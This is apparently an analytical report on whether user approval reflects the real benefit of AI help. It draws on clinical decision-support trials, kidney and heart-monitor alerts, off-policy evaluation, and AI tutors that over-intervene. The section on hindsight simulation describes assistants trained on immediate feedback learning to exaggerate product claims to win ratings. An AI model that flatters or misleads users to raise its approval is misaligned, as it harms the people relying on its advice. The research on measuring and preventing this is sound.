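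The figures for avoided errors imply that more than half of visits without the tool included a treatment error by the panel's standard, yet about 96% of the patients who answered felt better within eight days. Many of these errors evidently did not prevent a quick recovery. They could still have done harm that the call would not detect, such as by adding to antibiotic resistance or leaving a chronic disease untreated.

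Korom and colleagues also found that only 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate medicine went elsewhere for care after their visit, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Nobody assigned the medicines at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the result fits the studies in which patients were happier with an antibiotic prescription than without one. A clinic that judged its staff by whether patients went elsewhere might favour inappropriate prescriptions.

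Shadow mode also recorded possible harm from withholding help. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician who did not have the tool. AI Consult had logged several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but nobody saw them. An infant in the group with the tool also died after red alerts, at a time when the software did not display them reliably. Reviewers judged that both deaths might have been prevented if the clinicians had seen and followed the advice.

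### A second trial of the same tool

The first study could not establish whether AI Consult improved patients' health. A second trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), made that the main question. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and followed more than 9,000 of their patients for 14 days. Experts then decided which patients had experienced a treatment failure.

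Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not. But after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The direction probably changed because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of those in the comparison group. The best estimate is that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are also compatible with 13 prevented or one caused.

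A larger trial could narrow that range, but Bilal Mateen, one of the investigators, told NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that it would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment failures are so rare in primary care. His colleague Alastair Denniston explains in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients have conditions that clear up on their own, so even much better reasoning by clinicians may change few outcomes.

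About 98% of the comparison group avoided treatment failure without AI Consult. By Tian and Pearl's upper limit, no more than about 2% of the patients who did well with the tool could have needed it to avoid a failure within those 14 days. The calculation ignores sampling error and the uneven spread over clinics, but neither would change the conclusion that nearly all of these patients would have done well anyway.

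The tool did improve the clinicians' work. A panel reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds that it judged the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher with AI Consult. The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 92% of them as at least mostly safe and appropriate. But appropriate advice can still be unnecessary if it makes no difference to the patient. For example, a reminder to check a child's temperature may be good medicine but not help a child with a cold.

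Spending on antibiotics was also about 15 cents per patient lower with the tool. The tool cost four cents per patient to run, not including the costs of building and maintaining it.

Patients were equally satisfied in both groups, which shows that a clinician's decisions can improve without changing patients' ratings. The patients never saw the tool, so their ratings don't measure whether they approved of it.

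Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who uses AI Consult, told NPR about a baby she was about to send home with a cold. She checked his heart on the tool's advice and heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Because she had already made a diagnosis before getting that advice, she had unusually good evidence of what would have happened without it. She finds only about half of the tool's recommendations helpful, but she likes having the others because they give her a second opinion on her work.

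### Alerts for kidney injury

Hospitals have tested simpler alerts in much the same way. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, which laboratories usually detect by a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. It is common in hospital patients and easy to overlook, so an automatic warning seems likely to help.

In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested these alerts on 6,030 patients at six American hospitals. According to *Randomized trial of AKI alerts in hospitalized patients* (2020), the trial's published dataset, the software identified patients with the condition and sent alerts for a random selection of them. The main outcome was whether, within 14 days, the injury worsened or the patient needed dialysis or died. An NHS summary reports that this happened to 21.3% of patients with an alert and 20.9%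 of those without. The relative risk was 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.93 to 1.13, so the alerts are unlikely to have reduced the risk by more than about 7%.

Physician's Weekly reports that doctors who received alerts ordered more urine tests, measured creatinine more often and recorded the condition more often in patients' notes. A hospital that looked only at this activity could have concluded that the alerts were working.

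At the two hospitals without teaching programmes, 15.6% of patients with an alert died, compared with 8.6% of those without one. This could be chance, since the subgroup covers only two of the six hospitals, and nobody has established how an alert would have caused the deaths. Still, the result shows why a developer should not assume that a correct warning is harmless. These patients met the definition of kidney injury, so the alerts gave doctors accurate information, but on average this did not measurably help their patients.

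Other studies of kidney alerts are more favourable. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients. Deaths were no lower where hospitals used alerts, but the injury was less likely to get worse. Doctors also consulted kidney specialists more often, and fewer patients later received painkillers that can damage the kidneys. More patients had dialysis, which could mean better treatment or unnecessary treatment.

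A more specific alert has had better results. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested warnings about patients with kidney injury who were taking a drug that might make it worse. The Hospitalist reports that the trial included more than 5,000 patients, and that the alerts led doctors to stop significantly more of these drugs and one subgroup of patients did better as a result. The difference may be that this alert identified something doctors could do about the problem, while the earlier one only indicated that a patient had it. A benefit in a single subgroup still needs confirmation.

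### Heart monitors that found more disease

The Danish LOOP trial tested a different form of early warning, continuous heart monitoring for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can lead to blood clots and stroke. Many people have it without noticing. Doctors can treat it with anticoagulants, which prevent clots but also make bleeding more likely.

The LOOP trial, described in *Effects of Atrial Fibrillation Screening According to N-Terminal Pro-B-Type Natriuretic Peptide*, enrolled 6,004 people aged 70 to 90 who had no known atrial fibrillation but at least one other risk factor for stroke, such as diabetes or high blood pressure. A randomly chosen quarter received a small monitor under the skin, and the rest received usual care. If the monitor recorded an episode lasting six minutes or more and at least two senior cardiologists confirmed it, doctors recommended an anticoagulant.

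Monitoring tripled both the number of people diagnosed with atrial fibrillation and the number who started treatment. It did not significantly reduce strokes, according to *Prevalence and Prognostic Significance of Bradyarrhythmias in Patients Screened for Atrial Fibrillation*, a later analysis of the same trial.

This looks much like overdiagnosis. The monitors correctly detected the irregular rhythm, but many of the people they identified would probably never have had a stroke, even without the drug.

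The trial does not show that the treatment is useless. *Atrial fibrillation burden and oral anticoagulation*, a review, points out that most of the episodes in LOOP were brief and that strokes were fairly uncommon. People with longer episodes might benefit, but LOOP was not designed to compare the drug's effects in people with longer and shorter episodes. A modest reduction is also possible, even though the trial found no significant one. The result is evidence against treating everyone in whom a sensitive monitor detects an episode, but it does not show that monitoring never helps.

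### Activity prompts that lost their effect

An intervention's effect can also fade. In the HeartSteps trial, the 37 participants walked more on average in the half hour after the app sent a suggestion than when it sent nothing, but the difference shrank over the weeks.

A one-week trial would therefore have overstated the lasting benefit. People may have grown used to the suggestions, or the first few may have prompted the easiest changes. Such a decline is a reason to send fewer or better-timed suggestions rather than abandon them. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* reports that the researchers ran the trial partly to help later versions of HeartSteps choose when to suggest a walk.

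The choice of participants to analyse also matters. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, a reanalysis of the data, excluded people who had never interacted with the app, leaving 27 of the 37 participants. Its comparison is still fair because the app repeatedly randomised interventions for each remaining person. But it describes people interested enough to use the app, who are also the most likely to rate it.

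### How well did approval match the measured effect?

The table lists the most encouraging sign from each trial next to the effect the trial measured. For the kidney alerts and heart monitors, that sign is an increase in medical activity rather than anyone's opinion.

| Trial | Encouraging sign | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers, early 2025 | They believed that AI had cut task times by 20% | Tasks took 19% longer |
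| Programmers, from August 2025 | Many did not want to work without AI | Tasks took 4% to 18% less time, though the true saving could be larger or zero |
| AI Consult, first study | 94.5% of clinicians' ratings were thumbs-up | 13% fewer treatment errors, but no detectable difference in recovery |
| AI Consult, second trial | Experts rated 92% of red alerts as mostly or fully appropriate | No significant difference in treatment failure |
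| Kidney alerts, 2021 | Doctors ordered more tests and recorded the condition more often | No reduction in worsening injury, dialysis or death |
| Heart monitors | Three times as many diagnoses and treatments | No significant reduction in strokes |

The programmers of early 2025 are the only group here whose opinion was clearly wrong. The Kenyan clinicians said that AI Consult improved the quality of their care, and physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool agreed. A clinician can tell that a warning made her reconsider a prescription, but not whether the patient would have recovered on the original one, so her thumbs-up is not evidence that the patient needed the warning.

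High approval alone shows little about the size of an effect. Clinicians gave a thumbs-up to about 87% of the responses they rated in the first two weeks of the Penda study, but the tool had no clear effect on treatment errors over the first month. A developer who saw only those ratings would have thought the tool was already a success.

Changes in approval may be more informative. As Penda improved AI Consult, the share of thumbs-down ratings fell from about 13% to between 4% and 7%, and the tool's effect on treatment errors grew. Programmers became more attached to AI between METR's two trials, while the estimated effect moved from a slowdown towards a speedup. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and in both the tools were improving in ways that users could notice.

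These trials also cannot show how often approval misleads people in general, because researchers tend to test interventions whose value is in doubt, and surprising results attract more attention than expected ones. None of the trials involved a chatbot answering the public. The developer of such a chatbot has millions of ratings but usually no record of how the users fared.

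## What can stand in for a holdout, and can training use it?

When withholding help is too dangerous, slow or expensive, a developer can still learn something about what users would have done without it, by running the system without showing its output, testing it on cases that need no help, reweighting old records, or simulating the user with and without help. All of these give weaker evidence than a randomised holdout. Researchers have also used simulation to train AI tutors, which then rarely interrupted simulated students who were already right.

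### Running the system silently

*Shadow running* means logging a system's output without showing it to anyone, as Penda did for its comparison group. A developer can also do this for every user before launch, without running a trial. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for checking a model's accuracy in the hospital that will use it and estimating how many alerts staff would receive.

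Such a check can expose serious faults. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. In development, the model had a 90% chance of ranking a random infant with a blockage above a random one without. In the silent trial this fell to 50%, no better than chance. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had changed. After they corrected for this, the figure rose to between 85% and 91%.

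Shadow running also shows how people fare without the help, which is half of what a holdout measures. Suppose an assistant silently logs the repairs it would have offered for 1,000 programs, and 940 of the programs run without trouble for the next week. The repairs could have helped in at most 60 cases. If needed help does ten times as much good as unneeded help does harm, as in the earlier threshold model, even perfect repairs would have a net value of 60 × 10 − 940 = −340. The developer could drop the feature without trying it on anyone. If only 800 programs had run without trouble, the repairs might have a net value of up to 200 × 10 − 800 = 1,200, but the shadow run would not show how much of that value they would achieve.

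Poursoltan and colleagues therefore conclude that silent running cannot show whether acting on a system's output improves outcomes. Doctors may ignore an accurate alert or have no useful way to respond to it.

After launch, the records become harder to interpret. If a warning leads a nurse to prevent the predicted harm, the prediction looks wrong afterwards. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that a model can therefore seem to get worse because it is working. Retraining the system on those records might teach it to stop giving its most useful warnings.

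Shadow running also has the ethical problem of a holdout, because everyone goes without the help. This may be acceptable before launch, when nobody would have had the help anyway, but the log may still contain an emergency that nobody acts on. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that silent deployment complicates informed consent. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that silent trials vary widely in terminology and reporting and that no formal guidance exists.

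### Planting cases that need no help

A developer can also give the system cases known to need no help, as FixedBench did with bugs that somebody had already fixed. This doesn't require withholding help from real users, and the developer can repeat the test on every new version.

Planted cases show how often a system intervenes when nothing is wrong, but not how often users bring it such cases. An assistant that edits 35% of working scripts would make 14 needless edits per 1,000 requests if 4% of requests contain working scripts, and 140 if 40% do. A shadow run could give a rough estimate of that percentage.

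The developer must also be right that no help was needed. *DICE* (Pal, Ji and Srihari, 2026) tests AI tutors and counts any intervention after a student's correct answer as unneeded. Yet in one of its examples, a student says "I don't know. Is it 60?" The answer is 60, but the student gave no reasoning, so the recommended response is to ask for it. A tutor that followed this sensible advice would get a worse score.

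### Reweighting old records

*Off-policy evaluation* uses records of an old system to estimate how a new one would have performed. Suppose that whenever an old assistant found a certain minor fault, it offered a repair with a probability of 80% and otherwise stayed silent. A new version would offer the repair only 30% of the time. The developer multiplies each logged result by a weight, which *Breaking Determinism* (2025) gives as

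weight = new system's chance of taking the logged action ÷ old system's chance of taking it

| What the old assistant did | Cases | Users who did well | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offered a repair | 800 | 768 | 0.30 ÷ 0.80 = 0.375 | 288 |
| Stayed silent | 200 | 188 | 0.70 ÷ 0.20 = 3.5 | 658 |

The weighted total is 946, so about 94.6% of users would do well with the new version, compared with 95.6% under the old one. Cases with an offer get less weight because the new version makes fewer offers, and cases where the assistant stayed silent get more. If the old assistant's chance of offering a repair varied, for example because it made more offers to beginners, each case gets its own weight, so the developer needs a record of the chance that applied in each one.

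The method fails if the old assistant always offered the repair. The weight for silence would be 0.70 ÷ 0, and there would be no silent cases to weight. As *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) explains, the records contain no information about the results of actions the old system never took. The standard method needs a non-zero chance of every action in every situation, according to *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020). An assistant that always warns about unfamiliar attachments therefore provides no evidence about silence on those attachments, however often it stays silent about familiar ones.

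The estimate is also unreliable when silences are rare. If the old assistant stayed silent 1% of the time, 1,000 cases would include about ten silences, each with a weight of 70. One more bad result among those ten users would lower the estimate by seven percentage points. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that leaving out such a rare action can even reduce the average error, but notes that this defeats the purpose.

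Some methods work even if the old system made no random choices. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* uses cases close to the boundary between two actions. If an assistant warns whenever it puts the risk above 50%, users at 49% and 51% are probably much alike, but only the second group gets a warning. Comparing the two groups shows the warning's effect on borderline cases, but not on people at 5% or 95%. Developers can also pool records from successive versions that behaved differently, as long as the users and their problems did not change in the meantime. For ranked lists, *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) uses the randomness in what people click. This method would be harder to apply to a repair that an assistant has already made.

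Off-policy evaluation is therefore mostly useful for reusing data from an existing holdout. A company whose AI stays silent in a random 20% of cases can use the same records to assess many candidate versions. *AI as an intervention* recommends both silent trials and off-policy evaluation for choosing between medical models before paying for a randomised trial. However, if the records contain only thumbs-up clicks, off-policy evaluation will estimate only approval.

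### Asking for feedback after the consequences

Liang and colleagues found that a shopping assistant served people better when it was trained on judgments made after the outcome of a purchase. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, so they simulated them, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). One language model simulates the customer's decision and whether the product meets her requirement. A language model also acts as the evaluator, comparing two conversations after seeing their simulated outcomes. The training used 10,000 such comparisons.

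The method works because the evaluator no longer has to make a prediction that the assistant can influence. An evaluator who judges a conversation as soon as it ends has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can make that guess more optimistic by exaggerating. The simulated outcome depends on the product's actual features, regardless of what the assistant claimed, so exaggerating gains nothing even if the simulator makes mistakes.

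Training Llama-2-7B, a small assistant, on immediate feedback led to purchases with an average real value of −0.71, where buying nothing is worth 0. Training it on outcomes simulated by a model ten times its size raised the average to 0.18. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, the average was 0.12. Immediate feedback also led to worse decisions in simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice, and training on simulated outcomes again improved them.

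Even seeing the outcome does not show people what would have happened without the help. In the test with 200 people, buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, and people who bought nothing received no further information. A buyer who finds that her television has the resolution she wanted does not know whether she would have chosen the same one without the assistant.

Letting evaluators see further ahead does not solve this. Liang and colleagues prove that as evaluators see more of the future, their choices approach those of someone who sees all the consequences. But these are only the consequences of what the assistant did. Evaluators of a needless repair would learn more if one of the two answers they compared had left the script alone, because they would see that the program runs with or without the repair.

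### Training on the difference

Pal and colleagues built that comparison into the training of a mathematics tutor. At each step, their tutor chooses between accepting the student's answer and five kinds of intervention, such as correcting the arithmetic or giving a hint. OpenAI's GPT-5 had labelled thousands of moments in artificial lessons with the action it thought best, leaving 20,477 labels after the researchers removed inconsistent ones. Pal and colleagues then asked whether each recommended intervention would help more than accepting the answer. They define

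Intervention Value = expected progress with the intervention − expected progress without it

They estimate it in four steps:

1. Write the tutor's message from a fixed template for the chosen action.
2. Have a language model play the student and reply to it several times.
3. Have another model score each reply as 1 for helpful progress, 0.5 for partial progress and 0 for none, and average the scores.
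4. Do the same with the message that accepts the answer, and subtract its average.

If four replies to a hint scored 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 (average 0.625) and four replies to an acceptance scored 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 (average 0.5), the hint's Intervention Value would be the difference, 0.125.

By this measure, nearly half of the recommended interventions had zero or negative value. Pal and colleagues attribute this to the labelling model knowing the right answer, which made stepping in look justified. The AI teachers in INT-BENCH, which also had the solution, showed the same tendency. Labels from full dialogues had lower value than labels for single steps in both easier and harder versions of the problems, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. But the finding concerns a language model's advice about artificial students, so it does not show that half of what human tutors say is useless.

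The training has two stages. The tutor first learns to imitate all the labels equally. It then learns from them again with different weights. A label to accept the answer has a weight of 1, while a label to intervene has a weight equal to its Intervention Value, or 0 if that is negative. The training minimises

average of [−weight × log(probability of the labelled action)] + β × (distance from the first-stage tutor)

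A hint worth 0.3 therefore has less than a third of the influence of an acceptance, and a worthless hint has none. The second term limits how much unreliable estimates can change the tutor. Pal and colleagues set β, the strength of this limit, at 0.05. They can also add a penalty for intervening when the tutor is in use. With the penalty they chose, the tutor intervenes only if it estimates that the best intervention is at least 1.28 times as likely to be right as accepting.

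The evaluation compared DICE with other AI tutors on sessions of three increasingly hard problems, with a limit of 20 turns. Over-intervention means the tutor intervened when the simulated student was already right.

| Tutor | Solved all three | Over-intervention | Average turns | Accepted a wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the MathDial dialogues | 8.0% | 90.4% | 19.2 | 0.8% |
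| Model told to ask Socratic questions | 21.6% | 88.0% | 18.0 | 7.6% |
| SocraticLM | 37.6% | 42.0% | 14.9 | 40.0% |
| StratL | 44.0% | 76.8% | 15.1 | 27.2% |
| DICE without its answer check | 52.0% | 2.0% | 10.9 | 29.1% |
| Full DICE | 56.4% | 2.8% | 11.9 | 0.0% |

DICE almost eliminated over-intervention, and its students solved more problems in fewer turns. Most of the reduction came from training the tutor to choose explicitly among options that included accepting the answer. In a test of single decisions, the model behind DICE had an over-intervention rate of 26.8% before training and 1.8% after training on equally weighted labels. Weighting the labels by Intervention Value lowered the rate only slightly more, to 1.4%. The weighting helped a smaller model more. Its rate fell from 38.5% to 10.5% with equal weights and to 3.2% with Intervention Value weights.

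#### How far to trust the estimate

Pal and colleagues argue that errors by the simulated student or the judge matter less because the same two models assess both actions. This is true of errors that affect both actions equally. If the judge scores every reply 0.1 too high, subtracting one action's score from the other's removes the error. But if it scores only replies that follow a hint 0.1 too high, perhaps because they repeat the tutor's words, every hint will look 0.1 more valuable than it is. The subtraction also doesn't help if a simulated student recovers from mistakes, or follows hints, more readily than a child would.

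Chance also adds error. If scores typically vary by about 0.4 between replies and each average uses four replies, a hint with a true value of 0.1 will seem useless or harmful more than a third of the time. Many worthless hints will get positive estimates by luck and keep some weight in training.

The comparison also covers only the student's next reply. A hint therefore counts as useful even if the student would have found the mistake alone one step later, and as useless if it helps only after that reply. The alternative to intervening is also a message that accepts the answer. A student with a wrong answer may do worse after being told to move on than after hearing nothing, which would make interventions look better than they are.

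The tutor also had unusually good information. In Pal and colleagues' configuration, the model that chose the actions received the reference solution as well as the student's work, and a coding assistant rarely has the equivalent for a user's script. No human students took part, so the tests show only that DICE suits a small language model playing a student. In research on health chatbots, simulated patients have been poor guides to real ones.

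The idea does not require simulated people. For code, Goel and colleagues' method undoes one edit at a time to show what difference each edit makes to the actual program, as far as the tests can detect it. A developer could include that difference in the training reward.

### Planning around what the user can do alone

A system could also make this comparison while in use. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, model an adviser that estimates how well the user would decide alone and weighs the possible gain from advising against the risk that the user will stop listening. Their example is a car that warns its driver about collisions as she pulls into her own garage.

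In the model, the user is always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. The advice is never wrong, but she follows it only if she is paying attention. Her attention starts at 100%. Each piece of advice she does not need multiplies it by 0.7, and useful advice restores part of it. After three unneeded pieces of advice, her attention is down to 34%. If she then meets an unfamiliar situation, her chance of deciding correctly is 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.3, or about 54%, instead of the 100% it would be with full attention.

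In a simulated run of 100 decisions, the user was right 91% of the time with well-timed advice, 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. The best strategy was to stay silent in familiar situations. In further simulations the gain was smaller, with the user right 86.6% of the time with well-timed advice and 83.6% with constant advice. If the user was right only 80% of the time in familiar situations, the gain disappeared and the best strategy was to advise her every time.

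Steyvers and Mayer assume that the user can tell what she would have decided without the advice. The popularity paradox arises because users often cannot. If she mistook every needless warning for a useful one, her attention would never fall, and constant advice would be best in this model, because needless advice harms her only by reducing her attention. The model explains why a developer should avoid annoying users, but it would need a separate penalty for their lost time and the harm of needless changes. Steyvers and Mayer have not yet tested it on people.

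### When a system learns to stay silent too often

A penalty for needless help can teach a system to withhold help that users need. In FixedBench, the instruction that prevented the most needless edits also made agents more likely to leave faulty repairs alone. Cursor's reward, which scores making no suggestion above making one that the user is likely to reject, and others like it carry the same risk if users reject suggestions they need.

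DICE's results show the danger. The model told to ask Socratic questions accepted wrong final answers at a rate of 7.6%. The rate was 29.1% with DICE's choice of actions but without its answer check. Pal and colleagues brought it to zero by having a second model compare each answer with the reference solution before the tutor could accept it, and blocking final answers that did not match. This works for school mathematics, but an assistant that is unsure whether a script has a bug has no reference solution to check against.

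The training favours acceptance over intervention because Pal and colleagues reduce the weight of an intervention when its estimated value is low but always give acceptance its full weight, even where a hint might have helped more. On moments taken from full dialogues, the final tutor failed to intervene when it should have in 4.9% of cases and intervened needlessly in 3.6%.

A developer therefore needs to report two rates:

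- needless interventions ÷ cases that needed no help
- missed interventions ÷ cases that needed help

A system that never intervenes gets a perfect score for avoiding unneeded help and the worst possible score for giving needed help. If only 10% of cases need help, it is right 90% of the time.

Pal and colleagues divide needless interventions by all turns, including those where the student needed help. Accepting the student's answer was the recommended action in about 39% of their labelled cases. If the test cases had the same mix, the smaller model's rate of 38.5% before training means it intervened in nearly every case where it should have accepted the answer.

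The best balance between missing needed help and giving needless help depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users need help. A cautious assistant helps 70 of them and bothers 18 others, while an eager one helps 95 and bothers 180. If needed help earns ten points and needless help loses one, the eager assistant is better, by 770 points to 682. If needed help earns five points, the cautious one is better, by 332 to 295. Pal and colleagues gave equal weight to the rates of over-intervention and of accepting wrong answers when they chose their settings. But a security company might reasonably count a missed attack as hundreds of times worse than a needless warning.
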